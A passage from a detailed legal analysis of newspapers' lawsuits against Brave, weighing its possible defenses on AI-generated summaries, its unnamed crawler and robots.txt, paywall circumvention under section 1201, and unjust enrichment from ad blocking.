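The two rulings are consistent. A judge may see little protected expression in a brief list of facts drawn from an article, but more in a long paraphrase that keeps the reporter's structure. In October 2025, Judge Stein himself allowed a group of novelists to proceed with a claim against OpenAI over summaries. He held that a jury could find ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the book. That ruling is less helpful to the newspapers because it concerned an invented plot and characters, not facts like those the Tribune reported about the city's contract.

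In these rulings, the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, and decided only whether the claims could continue, not whether fair use applied. Still, Brave cannot count on getting the newspapers' claims dismissed just by calling its answers summaries. Its 2025 defense would cover an answer that really is "high-level", especially one that combines several sources, but would be much weaker for a detailed retelling of one article.

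An answer may quote a striking phrase or an official's statement without much legal risk. If it reproduces 1,200 words of a news story verbatim, nobody could seriously dispute that it resembles the article, and Brave would have to rely on fair use. *Harper & Row* would count against Brave because copying 400 words from a whole book was not fair use in that case, although the book was unpublished.

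Brave's argument in California did not really cover verbatim answers. Brave described its summaries as a model's own account of other people's pages, and said its search results never gave users the full text of any page. If the Tribune example is accurate, Brave will need either a new legal argument or a good explanation of why the answer was an error. Such an explanation might reduce the damages, but copyright infringement does not require intent, so a malfunction would not excuse the copying.

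### Whether the user makes the copy

Brave could also argue that the person who asked the question made the copy. It did not make this argument in its 2025 complaint, where it denied infringement on the basis of fair use, and it is not known to have made it in New York.

The argument comes from the volitional conduct rule, under which a company infringes directly only if its own conduct causes the copying. Supplying a machine that someone else operates is generally not enough. The company does not have to know that the copy is unlawful.

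The leading New York authority is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, in which the Second Circuit held that Cablevision's customers made the recordings on the cable company's remote video recorder. A customer chose a program and pressed a button, and the system automatically recorded it. The court compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers. Cablevision chose which channels to offer, as the court acknowledged, but not the programs on them. The court contrasted the recorder with video on demand, where the company selects the individual programs in advance.

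Perplexity relied on the same rule in its February 2026 motion against the Times and the Tribune. The motion was apparently still undecided when CNN sued Perplexity on May 28, and it is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled since. In August 2025, a judge refused to dismiss Dow Jones and the New York Post's older suit against Perplexity or move it out of New York. That decision was about which court should hear the case and did not address who makes the copies.

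The rule fits Ask Brave poorly in ordinary use. A Cablevision customer knew which program would be recorded and asked for a copy of it. Someone who asks Brave about road repairs does not choose the Tribune's article or ask anyone to copy it, and may not know it exists. Brave's software selects the article and how much of it the model receives, and controls the model's instructions, so Ask Brave seems closer to a video-on-demand service than to a recorder.

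*BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019) also favors the newspapers. Polyvore's website let people clip photographs from other sites and arrange them in collages. The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court because there was evidence that Polyvore's system had made extra copies that no user requested. The three judges disagreed about how the volitional conduct rule should work, so the law is less settled than *Cartoon Network* alone might suggest. The Supreme Court had already added to the uncertainty in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) by holding that a streaming service performed television programs publicly even though its subscribers started each stream.

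The prompt that produced the Tribune answer is missing. If the user pasted in the Tribune's headline and demanded the complete text, Brave's argument would be stronger because the user would have selected the work and asked for a copy of it. Brave would also have a better case that the example was unrepresentative. If the answer came from a plain question about the news, both arguments would be much weaker.

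A complete win on volitional conduct would protect Brave only for the answer itself. Brave copied the article into its index before anyone asked about it, and no user directed that copying. Brave would also struggle to blame the user for the text it passed to the model, because the user never sees that text and cannot control how much of it Brave sends.

The argument has nevertheless become more useful to Brave since the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. If the user makes the infringing copy, the newspapers must show that Brave is responsible for the user's infringement. New York judges let similar claims proceed against OpenAI and Cohere in 2025, but at that time knowledge of users' infringement could be enough for contributory liability. The newspapers would now have to show that Brave intended its users to infringe or built Ask Brave for that purpose, which would be hard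 to prove about a general question-answering service. The user might also have a fair use defense for a copy read privately at home, and if that defense succeeded, there would be no infringement for which Brave could be liable.

Vicarious liability would remain a risk. The newspapers may find direct profit from the infringing answers as hard to prove here as for the API, but they have a better argument on control. Brave has both the article and the model's answer before the user sees anything, so its software could compare the two and shorten any answer that copied too much.

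## Publishers' consent, the unnamed crawler and paywalls

Brave's crawler collects pages for the Brave index. The newspapers allege that they never agreed to its visits and cannot stop them. In a passage of their complaint quoted by Slashdot, the three papers accuse Brave of steps that "prevent the Publishers from blocking Brave's access" to their sites. Brave has not answered this allegation, but it already tells website owners that its crawler has no separate name and explains why.

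### How a website turns a crawler away

A program that requests a web page normally sends a label, called a user agent, that identifies it. Google's search crawler uses the name Googlebot. A website can publish rules for crawlers in its robots.txt file, and according to Google's documentation, a line in each set of rules names the crawler they apply to. The Chicago Tribune could, for example, let Googlebot visit every page and tell OpenAI's GPTBot to stay away. An asterisk in place of a name applies the rules to every crawler the file does not name.

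A crawler follows the rules in a website's robots.txt file only if its operator has programmed it to. A publisher can enforce those rules by having its server refuse requests from a particular user agent or internet address, but only if it can recognize the crawler's visits.

Robots.txt also controls only crawling, which means visiting and copying pages. Google warns site owners that a page its crawler may not visit can still appear in search results if Google finds the address in links on other sites. To keep a page out of the results, the owner adds a "noindex" tag to the page's code. The crawler has to fetch the page to find the tag, so noindex can't prevent the first copy.

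### Brave's policy

Brave says on its help page that its crawler "does not advertise a differentiated user agent" because it must avoid "discrimination from websites that allow only Google to crawl them". Brave does not crawl pages that Googlebot may not crawl. It removes pages with a noindex tag after its crawler fetches them again, and site owners can request a new fetch. News Corp cited the same help page in July 2026 as an admission that Brave masks its crawler, so the policy is older than the newspapers' suits.

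Brave's reason is somewhat persuasive. In 2007, Yang Sun and three colleagues at Pennsylvania State University examined the robots.txt files of thousands of websites and found that the sites favored Google's crawler over its rivals'. A new search engine that obeyed all of these files would have fewer pages in its index than Google, however good its technology was.

If the Tribune wanted to appear in Google but not in Brave, it could write a robots.txt file that allows Googlebot and uses an asterisk to bar all other crawlers. By convention, a crawler that the file does not name should then stay out. Brave's crawler follows the rule for Googlebot instead, so under Brave's stated policy it could still visit. The crawler's secret name is therefore only part of the problem, because on any site that admits Google, Brave apparently also disregards the standard way to refuse crawlers whose names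 the publisher doesn't know.

| What the Tribune does | Google's crawler | Brave's crawler, under its stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bars every crawler in robots.txt | Stays out | Stays out |
| Allows Googlebot and bars all others in robots.txt | Visits | Visits |
| Adds a general noindex tag | Visits, and Google drops the page | Visits, and Brave drops the page |
| Has its server refuse a crawler by name | Visits, unless the Tribune refuses Googlebot | Visits, because the Tribune has no name to refuse |
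| Requires a login before sending the text to anyone | Gets no text | Gets no text |

Novaknown describes the newspaper's choice about allowing Google and Brave to crawl its site as "both or neither". Google dominates search, so few newspapers could realistically choose neither. The Tribune could also write to Brave. That apparently worked for News Corp, but the Times says Brave ignored its requests.

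Other companies give publishers more choice. Apple's crawler, Applebot, follows a site's rules for Googlebot only if the site has none for Applebot, so any publisher can block Applebot while still allowing Googlebot. Google lets publishers use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to control whether their pages help improve its Gemini products, although no crawler uses that name.

Brave could create a similar name for the Search API. A newspaper could then stay in Brave Search but refuse to let Brave sell its text to AI companies, and Brave would not have to reveal which visits came from its crawler. Brave's fear of discrimination explains why it does not name its search crawler, but it is a much weaker reason for not offering a separate choice about AI.

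There is some evidence that Brave's crawler has a name. Known Agents' *What is Bravebot?*, an entry in a directory of web crawlers, lists a user agent called Bravebot that contains a link to Brave's help page. According to the directory, Brave operates Bravebot, which visits sites to build the index or because a customer has requested data. The entry conflicts with the help page and with the newspapers' allegation, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that Brave "has never disclosed the name of its 'bot'". Brave may have started to identify some of its visits without updating the page. Or the entry may describe someone else's program, since anyone can put any name in a user agent. If Brave does use the name now, publishers can block Bravebot from now on, but that would not excuse copies Brave made while its crawler was anonymous.

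None of the newspapers' five counts is about the crawler's missing name, but the newspapers could cite it as evidence of bad faith when they contest fair use. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), the Second Circuit treated bad faith as relevant to the first fair use factor but did not let it decide the case. The Supreme Court has since expressed doubt, in *Google v. Oracle*, that bad faith matters to fair use at all. The secrecy probably weakens a consent defense more than a fair use defense.

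### Implied permission

A copyright owner can give permission through conduct, which lawyers call an implied license. The best-known example in search is *Field v. Google*, a Nevada case. Blake Field, a lawyer and writer, put 51 of his works on his website and then sued Google for letting users open stored (cached) copies of his pages from the search results. He knew that a "no-archive" tag would have prevented this without removing his pages from the results, and he deliberately left it out. The court held that Field had given Google an implied license because he knew how Google would use his pages and encouraged it.

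Brave could similarly argue that the newspapers gave it an implied license. Newspapers know that search engines copy their pages, generally want readers to find them through search, and can add a noindex tag to any page they want to keep out of search results. If a court agreed, Brave would not need fair use for whatever the license covered.

Brave is not known to have argued that any publisher consented to being indexed. In its 2025 complaint, Brave described News Corp's pages as publicly available and mentioned noindex, but it relied on fair use and never claimed permission. Novaknown lists "The newspapers asked to be indexed" as part of Brave's case but doesn't attribute the point to any statement by Brave.

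The newspapers have a good answer. Field could have refused the cached copies and kept his place in Google's results, so his silence was a real choice. The Tribune cannot refuse Brave through its website without also giving up Google. Its failure to use noindex shows that it wants to be in Google, but is very little evidence that it consents to Brave.

New York law is also less favorable to Brave than the Nevada ruling. In *SmithKline Beecham v. Watson* (2000), the Second Circuit described implied licenses as narrow and said they typically arise when one person creates a work at another's request and hands it over for that person's use. In *Meltwater*, Judge Cote refused to infer a license from the absence of robots.txt rules against Meltwater's crawler.

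The Times's reported requests to stop would weaken the argument further. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), a writer sued over cached copies of his work, and a federal court in Pennsylvania found an implied license because he had not used the available opt-out. But the court also held that he could withdraw a license nobody had paid for, and that he might have done so by suing. By that reasoning, any permission the Times gave ended no later than November 2, 2026, and probably when Brave received the first request.

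Brave's consent argument would therefore be stronger for copies it made before it heard from the Times, and against the other three papers, which are not known to have objected before they sued. The papers' old robots.txt files could also matter. If the Tribune's file barred all unnamed crawlers, the paper had refused permission in the standard way, but if the file allowed every crawler, Brave could plausibly argue that it had permission.

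Even then, an invitation to index pages for search would not obviously extend to selling long passages to AI companies, as News Corp objected in California. An implied license would probably best cover ordinary search, where Brave also has its strongest fair use defense and needs permission least.

*Field* also accepted a related defense called estoppel, which prevents owners from suing over conduct they led the defendant to believe they accepted. Estoppel, too, would fail after a clear request to stop. Before such a request, Brave would have to show that the newspapers knew what it was doing and that it relied on their silence. Their knowledge would be difficult to prove because publishers couldn't recognize Brave's crawler.

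### Website terms of service

Publishers also refuse permission in their terms of service. The Times, for example, changed its terms in August 2023 to prohibit using its content to train AI. None of the newspapers' claims relies on such terms, but if one did, Brave could reuse the arguments it made against News Corp in 2025.

Brave's main argument against contractual limits on the use and copying of website content was that section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts them. It argued that copyright covers this kind of material, and that a contractual right to impose such limits is equivalent to copyright.

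The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website of song lyrics, most of which it doesn't own. It arranged the apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the same pattern appeared in Google's results. Genius sued Google for breaching its terms of service, which prohibited commercial copying. The court held that federal law preempted the claim because Genius was in substance trying to control copying. The decision is not binding precedent, but it may help explain why the newspapers left contract claims out of their suits.

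Brave's argument that it had never agreed to News Corp's terms would be riskier in New York. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used an automated program to query a database of website owners every day, and each response included terms that prohibited using the data for marketing. Verio said it had never accepted them, but the Second Circuit held that a company that keeps taking something while knowing the conditions attached to it can be bound by them without clicking "I agree". Brave could reply that a crawler does not read terms and that News Corp's terms did not come with every page Brave copied. That reply would be weaker for visits after a publisher had sent Brave a letter about its terms.

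Even if preemption prevented the newspapers from enforcing the terms as a contract, they could still use the terms as evidence that they had refused permission.

### Whether the crawler collects subscriber-only text

The newspapers allege that Ask Brave reproduces articles from behind their paywalls, which implies that Brave has the text. In its 2025 complaint to the California court, Brave said that it "never accesses or indexes" content that a provider puts behind a paywall or requires a login to read. Later in the complaint, it made a narrower statement about content that a provider places "only behind a paywall". The word "only" may be accidental, but it could make a large difference, because publishers often make paywalled articles available in other ways.

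Many publishers let Google's search crawler, Googlebot, read the full text of paywalled articles while showing human visitors an offer to subscribe, because a search engine can rank an article more accurately if it has the full text. Google normally penalizes sites that show its crawler something different from what people see, but it allows this for paywalls if the publisher labels the subscriber-only part in the page's code. Google also warns that other crawlers often fake the Googlebot name. Unless a publisher checks that a visitor really comes from Google, anyone who uses that name can get the full text.

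Novaknown writes that Brave reaches paywalled pages "the same way Google does", but gives no evidence. Brave's policy does not imply this either, because Brave says only that it follows the rules for Googlebot, which it can do without pretending to be Googlebot. If its crawler looks like an ordinary browser, a site that opens its paywall only for Google should show Brave the same subscription offer it shows readers.

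Brave could have obtained the text in less deceptive ways. Some newspapers allow every visitor a few free articles, and a crawler may count as a new visitor. Some publish breaking news free and put it behind the paywall later, by which time a search engine may already have a copy. Some websites send the full article to every browser and rely on the browser to hide it from nonsubscribers. Articles also appear on other companies' sites, with or without the publisher's permission.

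In these situations, both accounts could be partly true. Brave could honestly say that its crawler had collected only what websites sent to anyone who asked, without ever logging in or using a subscriber's account, while the Tribune could also be right that most readers had to pay for the same article.

Brave could also have obtained paywalled text through the Web Discovery Project, an optional setting in its browser. Brave says its crawler is "partially powered by information provided by users" who turn the setting on. If a subscriber's browser passed on the text of paywalled articles, Brave's statement to the California court would be very hard to defend. There is no public evidence that this happens. Brave describes the project as privacy-preserving and has published its code, so the newspapers' experts can check whether it collects such text.

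Records should be able to resolve the dispute. The newspapers' servers log each request and what they sent in reply, but the newspapers can't identify Brave's visits without the internet addresses its crawler used.

An innocent explanation would protect Brave's credibility but would not make the copying lawful, because articles that are free to read are still under copyright. If the records showed that Brave's crawler had posed as Googlebot to get past paywalls, Brave would be in much more trouble, and the newspapers might try to extend their circumvention count to the crawler. According to Rijo, that count currently targets only the browser's paywall blocker.

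### Which paywalls section 1201 protects

In the circumvention count, Brave is accused of helping users of its browser read subscriber-only articles without paying. Brave has given no known answer to this allegation, so the defenses below are ones it could raise but has not.

The newspapers rely on two provisions of section 1201. Subsection (a)(1)(A) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and subsection (a)(2) prohibits supplying the means to do it. Both require the newspapers to prove that their paywalls effectively control access. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access to the work. A login with a subscriber's password is a straightforward example.

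The word "effectively" can cover a measure that is easy to defeat. When film studios sued over a program that decrypted DVDs, the defendants argued that the encryption was too weak to qualify. Judge Lewis Kaplan, of the Manhattan court that will hear the newspapers' suits, rejected this argument in 2000 because it would limit the law's protection to measures that nobody could break.

But a request to stay away does not count as an access control. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a section 1201 claim in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, in which the publisher of PCMag and Mashable alleged that OpenAI's crawlers had ignored its robots.txt files. The judge held that robots.txt controls access to a website no more effectively than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a court had treated robots.txt as a protective measure, but in that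 case the Internet Archive had set up its system to enforce the file.

*Ziff Davis* supports Brave's defense of its crawler. If ignoring a robots.txt rule addressed to a named crawler does not violate section 1201, ignoring a general rule for unnamed crawlers shouldn't either. Bloomberg Government reports that Reddit has sued Perplexity under the DMCA over data scraping, using a different theory. Reddit alleges that the companies involved evaded technical barriers that Google uses to protect its search results, which is closer to bypassing an access control than to ignoring a robots.txt rule. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled on that theory.

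*Ziff Davis* is less helpful to Brave on the paywall blocker. A paywall that withholds an article until a subscriber logs in is much more than a request, and Brave could not plausibly compare it to a sign. Brave would have a better argument about a website that sends the whole article to every visitor and relies on the browser to hide it. It could argue that the newspaper has already sent the text and that people may decide what their own browsers display.

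*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) supports this argument. Lexmark's printers had an authentication system, but anyone who bought a printer could read the program inside without going through that system. The Sixth Circuit held that the system did not control access to the program, and compared it to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. By the same reasoning, hiding text that the reader's computer has already received might not control access to it.

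Recent YouTube cases point the other way. YouTube sends every visitor's browser code that works out where to find a video file, and record companies say this code prevents people from downloading the file. Yout, a service for saving YouTube videos, asked a federal court in Connecticut to declare that it did not violate section 1201. The court dismissed the suit in 2022, and Yout appealed to the Second Circuit. A ruling on the appeal would bind the judge in Brave's case, but whether the Second Circuit has ruled is unconfirmed. In early 2026, in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a federal magistrate judge in California let a YouTube creator proceed with a claim that another creator had used a downloading tool on his videos. The claim survived at that early stage even though anyone could watch the videos for free.

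These decisions suggest that a measure can qualify even if it runs in the visitor's own browser and the work is partly open to the public. Brave could still distinguish the decisions, because YouTube's code must run before the browser can get the file, whereas some paywalls act on text that the browser already has. The answer may differ between newspapers, and even between the Times's websites, depending on how each paywall worked at the time.

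### Using a circumvention tool and supplying one

Under subsection (a)(1)(A), the newspapers have to show that Brave itself circumvented a paywall. Brave could reply that the reader did, by turning on the setting and opening the article. The newspapers would say that Brave wrote the software and the reader only turned it on. This resembles the argument over who makes the copy when Ask Brave answers a question, and it is hard to predict how a court would resolve it.

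The newspapers don't need to win that argument under subsection (a)(2), which covers supplying tools and seems the greater danger to Brave. They need only prove that the tool's maker designed it primarily for circumvention, that it has little other commercial purpose or use, or that the company markets it for circumvention.

Section 1201 covers a "component, or part" of a product, so the newspapers can single out the paywall blocker even though Brave might say that millions of people use its browser for lawful purposes. The blocker's name makes it difficult to argue that Brave designed it for something else. The alleged slogan "Bypass Paywalls" is worse for Brave, because "bypass" is one of the verbs that section 1201 uses to define circumvention.

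*Cox v. Sony* probably does not help Brave here either, because subsection (a)(2) sets out its own test for people who supply tools.

The newspapers still have to show that the setting works on their own sites. A claim that it works on hundreds of top publishers' sites does not prove that it defeats the Times's paywall, and if it failed on a publisher's site, it would be weak evidence of injury to that publisher.

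Brave could also cite a provision under which computer products do not have to be designed to respond to any particular technological measure. A browser maker can reasonably argue that it has no duty to make every paywall work, and that a general privacy feature may interfere with some of them as a side effect. But the provision does not protect a component that the ban on tools otherwise covers, so it would help Brave defend a general blocking feature much more than a setting it built and advertised for paywalls.

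Section 1201 has an exception that lets people disable hidden data collection to protect their personal information, but only if doing so has no other effect on anyone's ability to get access to a work. Opening a paywalled article plainly has such an effect. The exception also applies only to people who circumvent access controls, not to companies that supply the tools, even if those companies sell privacy.

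### Why fair use may be no defense

The Second Circuit considered fair use under section 1201 in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal in the DVD case. Eric Corley's magazine, 2600, had posted the decryption program on its website and linked to copies elsewhere. Corley argued that people needed the program to make fair use of films, for example to quote a scene in a review.

Section 1201 states that it does not affect defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use. The court rejected Corley's reading of this as permission to circumvent for a fair purpose. It held that the law prohibits getting around the digital lock, regardless of what people do with the work afterwards. It added that fair use does not guarantee access in the most convenient form, and that a reviewer could still film a scene from the screen.

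Because *Corley* binds the Manhattan court, Brave probably cannot defend the paywall blocker by arguing that some users want to quote an article in their research, or that reading one at home harms nobody. The Second Circuit left open whether the Constitution might protect fair use in some other section 1201 case, but a setting that opens commercial news sites would be an unpromising test.

A better argument for Brave comes from *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over universal remote controls for garage doors. The Federal Circuit held that circumvention is unlawful only if it is reasonably related to a right that copyright protects. Homeowners who opened their own garages infringed no copyright, so the company that sold them the remotes was not liable. Brave could say that reading a news article does not infringe copyright either, because copyright gives owners control over copying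 and distribution, not reading. The newspapers would reply that a browser has to copy an article to display it, and that their subscriptions depend on controlling access.

New York courts do not have to follow *Chamberlain*, and the Ninth Circuit rejected its approach in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically. The wording of section 1201 also favors the newspapers because it does not mention infringement as a condition. Brave's best chance on this count is probably to show that particular paywalls did not control access. Brave could also remove the setting, which would limit any future violations without affecting its search engine or its AI business. The newspapers could still sue over the period when the setting was available.

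## Ad blocking and the claim to Brave's advertising revenue

In their unjust enrichment count, the newspapers seek the money Brave has earned by selling its own ads while its browser blocks the ads on their sites. Brave has given no known answer to this count, but it did respond to an earlier complaint about its advertising. In April 2016, seventeen newspaper publishers, including the Times, told Brave that its advertising plans were illegal, and Brave published a rebuttal the same day.

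### How Brave blocks ads and where it sells them

When someone opens an article on the Chicago Tribune's site, the Tribune's server sends the page along with instructions to fetch other items. These include ads, which often come from outside advertising companies' servers. Those companies may also record what the reader looks at and recognize them on other sites.

Brave's browser compares the address of each item a page requests with lists of known advertising and tracking servers. If it finds a match, it blocks the request and may also hide the empty space on the page. The ad never loads, so the Tribune generally earns nothing from it. By default, the browser mostly allows ads that a website serves from its own address, though users can choose a stricter setting. A newspaper could therefore get some ads past the blocker by serving them itself, but it would have to give up much of the outside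 technology that publishers use to sell ads.

Brave's own ads appear in places that Brave controls. Brave has sold sponsored images on the new tab page, ads in its Brave News feed and Brave Search results, and pop-up notifications for users who opt in. Users who join its rewards program receive a share of some of this revenue in a cryptocurrency called the Basic Attention Token.

| Practice | What happens to a Tribune reader | In the newspapers' suits | Brave today |
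|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an ad | The Tribune's ad does not load | Alleged | Yes, by default |
| Replacing an ad | Brave's ad appears in the same place on the Tribune's page | Unclear from press accounts | Apparently not |
| Selling ads elsewhere | Brave's ad appears on a new tab or in search results | Alleged | Yes |

The uncertainty about replacement comes from how reporters have described the complaints. Rijo writes that the newspapers accuse Brave of profiting from advertising "it substitutes for theirs", but he summarizes the count itself as Brave blocking publishers' ads and selling its own. The summary fits Brave's current products better. The newspapers may mean substitution in an economic sense, because an advertiser who cannot reach Brave's users on the Tribune's pages may buy an ad from Brave instead.

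### The 2016 dispute

Brave released its first browser in January 2016 with a plan to remove the ads that outside companies supplied to publishers' pages, put its own ads in their place and divide the revenue. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers* (2016) put the publishers' share at 55%. Brave described that share as "up to 70%", with 15% for itself and 15% for its users. The higher figure may assume that users passed their 15% on to the sites they read.

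The trade group now called the News Media Alliance (2016) published the letter that the seventeen publishers sent to Brave's chief executive, Brendan Eich, on April 7. Tribune Publishing, which then owned the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel, signed it, but the New York Daily News did not. The publishers called Brave's plan "indistinguishable from a plan to steal our content". They said the industry spent more than $5 billion a year on reporting in the United States and that online ads paid for part of it. They also refused in advance any money Brave might offer them.

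They also threatened to sue on many grounds, including copyright and trademark infringement, unfair competition, misappropriation and breach of their websites' terms of use, but not unjust enrichment. According to MediaPost, their copyright theory was that Brave would infringe by reproducing articles, photos and videos without the original ads.

Brave's reply, which VentureBeat printed in full, dealt mainly with this copyright theory. Brave said that a browser does not republish a page, because it only assembles the page on the user's device and may leave out or rearrange any part of it. Brave argued that if this counted as republication, so would the Reader mode in Apple's Safari, a text-only browser or a screen reader for blind people. According to Boing Boing's *Publishers call Brave's privacy-centric browser "illegal"; Brave responds* (2016), Eich added that publishers write web pages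 in HTML, which is designed to leave the final presentation to the browser.

This was a good answer to the copyright theory, which the newspapers apparently haven't revived against ad blocking. It was less convincing as a defense of replacing ads, because Brave planned to sell the space, whereas a screen reader leaves out ads it can't use.

CIO's *U.S. newspapers threaten to sue Brave browser maker over ad-blocking scheme* reported that the newspapers' trade group supported its members. The group also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to act against software that blocks web content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the request. It argued that people have many legitimate reasons to avoid tracking, and that banning privacy software because it might interfere with some newspapers' paywalls would harm consumers.

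None of the seventeen publishers is known to have sued Brave over the plan. In its July 2026 filing, News Corp said it believed that Brave had stopped replacing ads in response to the letter. It is unclear how widely Brave ever carried out the plan.

If Brave has stopped replacing ads, it has given up the practice that was hardest to defend, but publishers have also lost the share of revenue that came with it. In 2016, Brave said it sympathized with publishers about "the damage that pure ad blockers do" to their income, and presented revenue sharing as the solution. A publisher can still register to receive voluntary contributions from Brave's users. Apart from these contributions, Brave's browser now affects the Tribune's pages much as a pure ad blocker would, and the newspapers can quote Brave's own description of the damage.

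### What the newspapers must prove

Under New York law, a plaintiff claiming unjust enrichment must show that the defendant was enriched, that this happened at the plaintiff's expense, and that equity and good conscience do not permit the defendant to keep the money. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, set out these elements in *Mandarin Trading v. Wildenstein* (2011).

Brave earns money from ads, so the enrichment element should be easy to prove. It is harder to establish how much of that money comes from blocking the newspapers' ads. Brave would subtract what it pays its users and argue that advertisers pay to reach people who like a fast, private browser.

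Brave's advertising revenue does not necessarily come at the newspapers' expense. Suppose a Brave user opens a new tab, sees a sponsored image of a car, and then goes to the Tribune's site, where the browser blocks three ads. The Tribune loses what those ads would have earned. But Brave had already shown the car ad, and would have earned the same amount if the user had gone to Wikipedia, which has no ads to block.

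The newspapers' best answer is that ad blocking attracts the users whose attention Brave sells. This is very probably true, since Brave promotes the feature heavily. It would still be hard to determine how much of Brave's revenue is attributable to four newspapers among all the websites its users visit. A closer link between the newspapers' work and that revenue would help them. Brave News, for example, has shown ads next to publishers' headlines, but press accounts do not mention it as part of this count.

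**Equity and good conscience.** The newspapers can claim unjust enrichment without showing that Brave committed fraud or broke a contract, but New York's courts do not allow the claim for everything that seems unfair. In *Corsello v. Verizon* (2012), building owners complained that Verizon had attached equipment to their walls to serve other customers without paying for the space. The Court of Appeals dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because it added nothing if their other claims succeeded and could not make up for the defects in those claims if they failed.

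This ruling is awkward for the newspapers. Ad blocking itself would not be unlawful under any of their other counts, so the fifth count doesn't just repeat them. But Brave can challenge the newspapers to identify the legal wrong in blocking an ad. If they say that Brave interfered with their contracts with advertisers, that is an established claim with stricter requirements, and they did not bring it.

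The ten-year delay may also limit how much revenue the newspapers can recover. New York generally allows three years for an unjust enrichment claim that seeks money and six years for one that seeks equitable relief. The Times has known about Brave's ad blocking since at least April 2016, so it probably cannot recover revenue from the early years. The time limit would not prevent the newspapers from claiming more recent revenue.

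### Preemption

The newspapers say this count does not depend on copying, and it will avoid preemption only if a court agrees. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights.

The Second Circuit has applied this rule to unjust enrichment. In *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures* (2004), a partnership claimed that film companies had profited unfairly from its rights in James Jones's novel *The Thin Red Line*. Unlike copyright law, state law required the partnership to prove that the companies were enriched, but the court held that this extra requirement did not make the claim different enough from a copyright claim. Federal law preempted it because the partnership was in substance trying to control the adaptation of a book.

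A court will therefore look at what the newspapers have to prove, not just how they describe their claim. If they argue that Brave makes money because people come to read their articles, the claim is at serious risk, because it treats the articles as the thing Brave exploited, and copyright already governs the display and copying of articles. The claim has a much better chance of surviving if they argue that Brave stopped a newspaper from showing an ad that someone had paid for, since the newspaper usually doesn't own the copyright in the ad and Brave did not copy it.

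Brave could quote the 2016 letter in support of preemption. In it, The Times and Tribune Publishing complained that Brave would republish their "copyrighted content to support Brave's illegal advertising model", which sounds like a copyright claim. But the letter is not conclusive, because it concerned a different plan and the newspapers are free to choose a different theory now.

The newspapers' request for money could cause them more trouble than the letter. If they seek revenue from ads that Brave showed beside its search results or AI answers, they will have to explain how that revenue relates to ad blocking. The natural explanation is that their articles helped produce those results and answers, but that would bring copying back into the claim. It would be safer for them to seek only revenue they can connect to the browser, though this may be much less.

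### How closely the parties must be connected

Brave's second possible defense is that its relationship with the newspapers is too remote. New York courts reject unjust enrichment claims on that ground, although such claims do not require a contract between the two sides.

In *Sperry v. Crompton* (2007), a tire buyer sued companies that had allegedly fixed the prices of chemicals used to make rubber. The Court of Appeals accepted that he might have paid more as a result, but found his connection to the chemical makers too weak. Brave's connection to the newspapers is closer because its software acts directly on their pages.

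*Georgia Malone v. Rieder* (2012) is a more serious problem for the newspapers. A real estate consultant prepared property reports for a developer, who allegedly failed to pay for them and passed them to a rival broker. The rival then earned a commission on a sale. The consultant could identify the specific work it had done and the specific payment the rival had received, but the Court of Appeals still dismissed its claim against the rival because the two firms had not dealt with each other.

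Brave would say that it has not dealt with the newspapers either. Its main contact with the Times about advertising seems to have been in 2016, when Brave offered a share of the revenue and the Times and the other publishers refused. The newspapers could reply that the consultant's rival had only received documents from someone else, whereas Brave deliberately designed software to remove ads from other companies' websites. The distinction is fair, but the court in *Georgia Malone* looked for dealings between the parties, and one-sided interference is not obviously a dealing. The lack of dealings is probably a better defense for Brave than preemption, because it does not depend on which version of the newspapers' argument the court accepts.

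### Brave's case for ad blocking

Brave has long defended ad blocking by citing user choice, privacy and security. A judge would have to consider these reasons in deciding whether it is unfair for Brave to keep its profits, though they are not legal defenses in themselves.

Solid evidence supports the security argument. In its 2016 reply, Brave pointed out that outside advertising companies had recently delivered malicious ads to the websites of the Times and the BBC. In December 2022, the FBI advised people to use an ad blocker when searching the internet, because criminals were buying ads that impersonated real businesses.

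Privacy is a good reason to block trackers, but it does not fully explain why Brave blocks ads. The browser can't determine from a list of advertising servers whether a particular ad collects personal data, so it may also block an outside company's ad that tracks nobody. Privacy also doesn't explain why Brave should sell ads shown to the same people. Brave says its ads are less intrusive, which may be true, but a newspaper receives no income from them.

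People choose to install Brave and can turn off its ad blocking on any site. But Brave blocks ads by default, so some users have presumably never separately decided whether to block the Tribune's ads.

In legal terms, the argument is that readers have no duty to load ads. Someone who opens a free article doesn't have to look at the ads, and may request the text from the newspaper's server without requesting anything from an advertising company's server. If readers may refuse ads, Brave can argue that it does nothing wrong by helping them. A newspaper that objects can withhold its articles from people who block ads, and VentureBeat reported in 2016 that some publishers had begun using software against ad blockers.

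This argument seems right about readers, but the newspapers are suing Brave, not readers. They can accept that anyone may refuse an ad and still object to a company that removes competitors' ads by default while selling its own. The argument would also be somewhat weaker if Brave's browser bypassed the software that newspapers use to turn away people who block ads.

Another possible defense, which Brave has not publicly raised, is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but it also protects companies that provide tools for blocking material that they or their users consider objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied this protection to security software that blocked programs which displayed ads. The newspapers insist that this count has nothing to do with copying, which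 could make it easier for Brave to invoke Section 230, because the protection does not extend to intellectual property claims.

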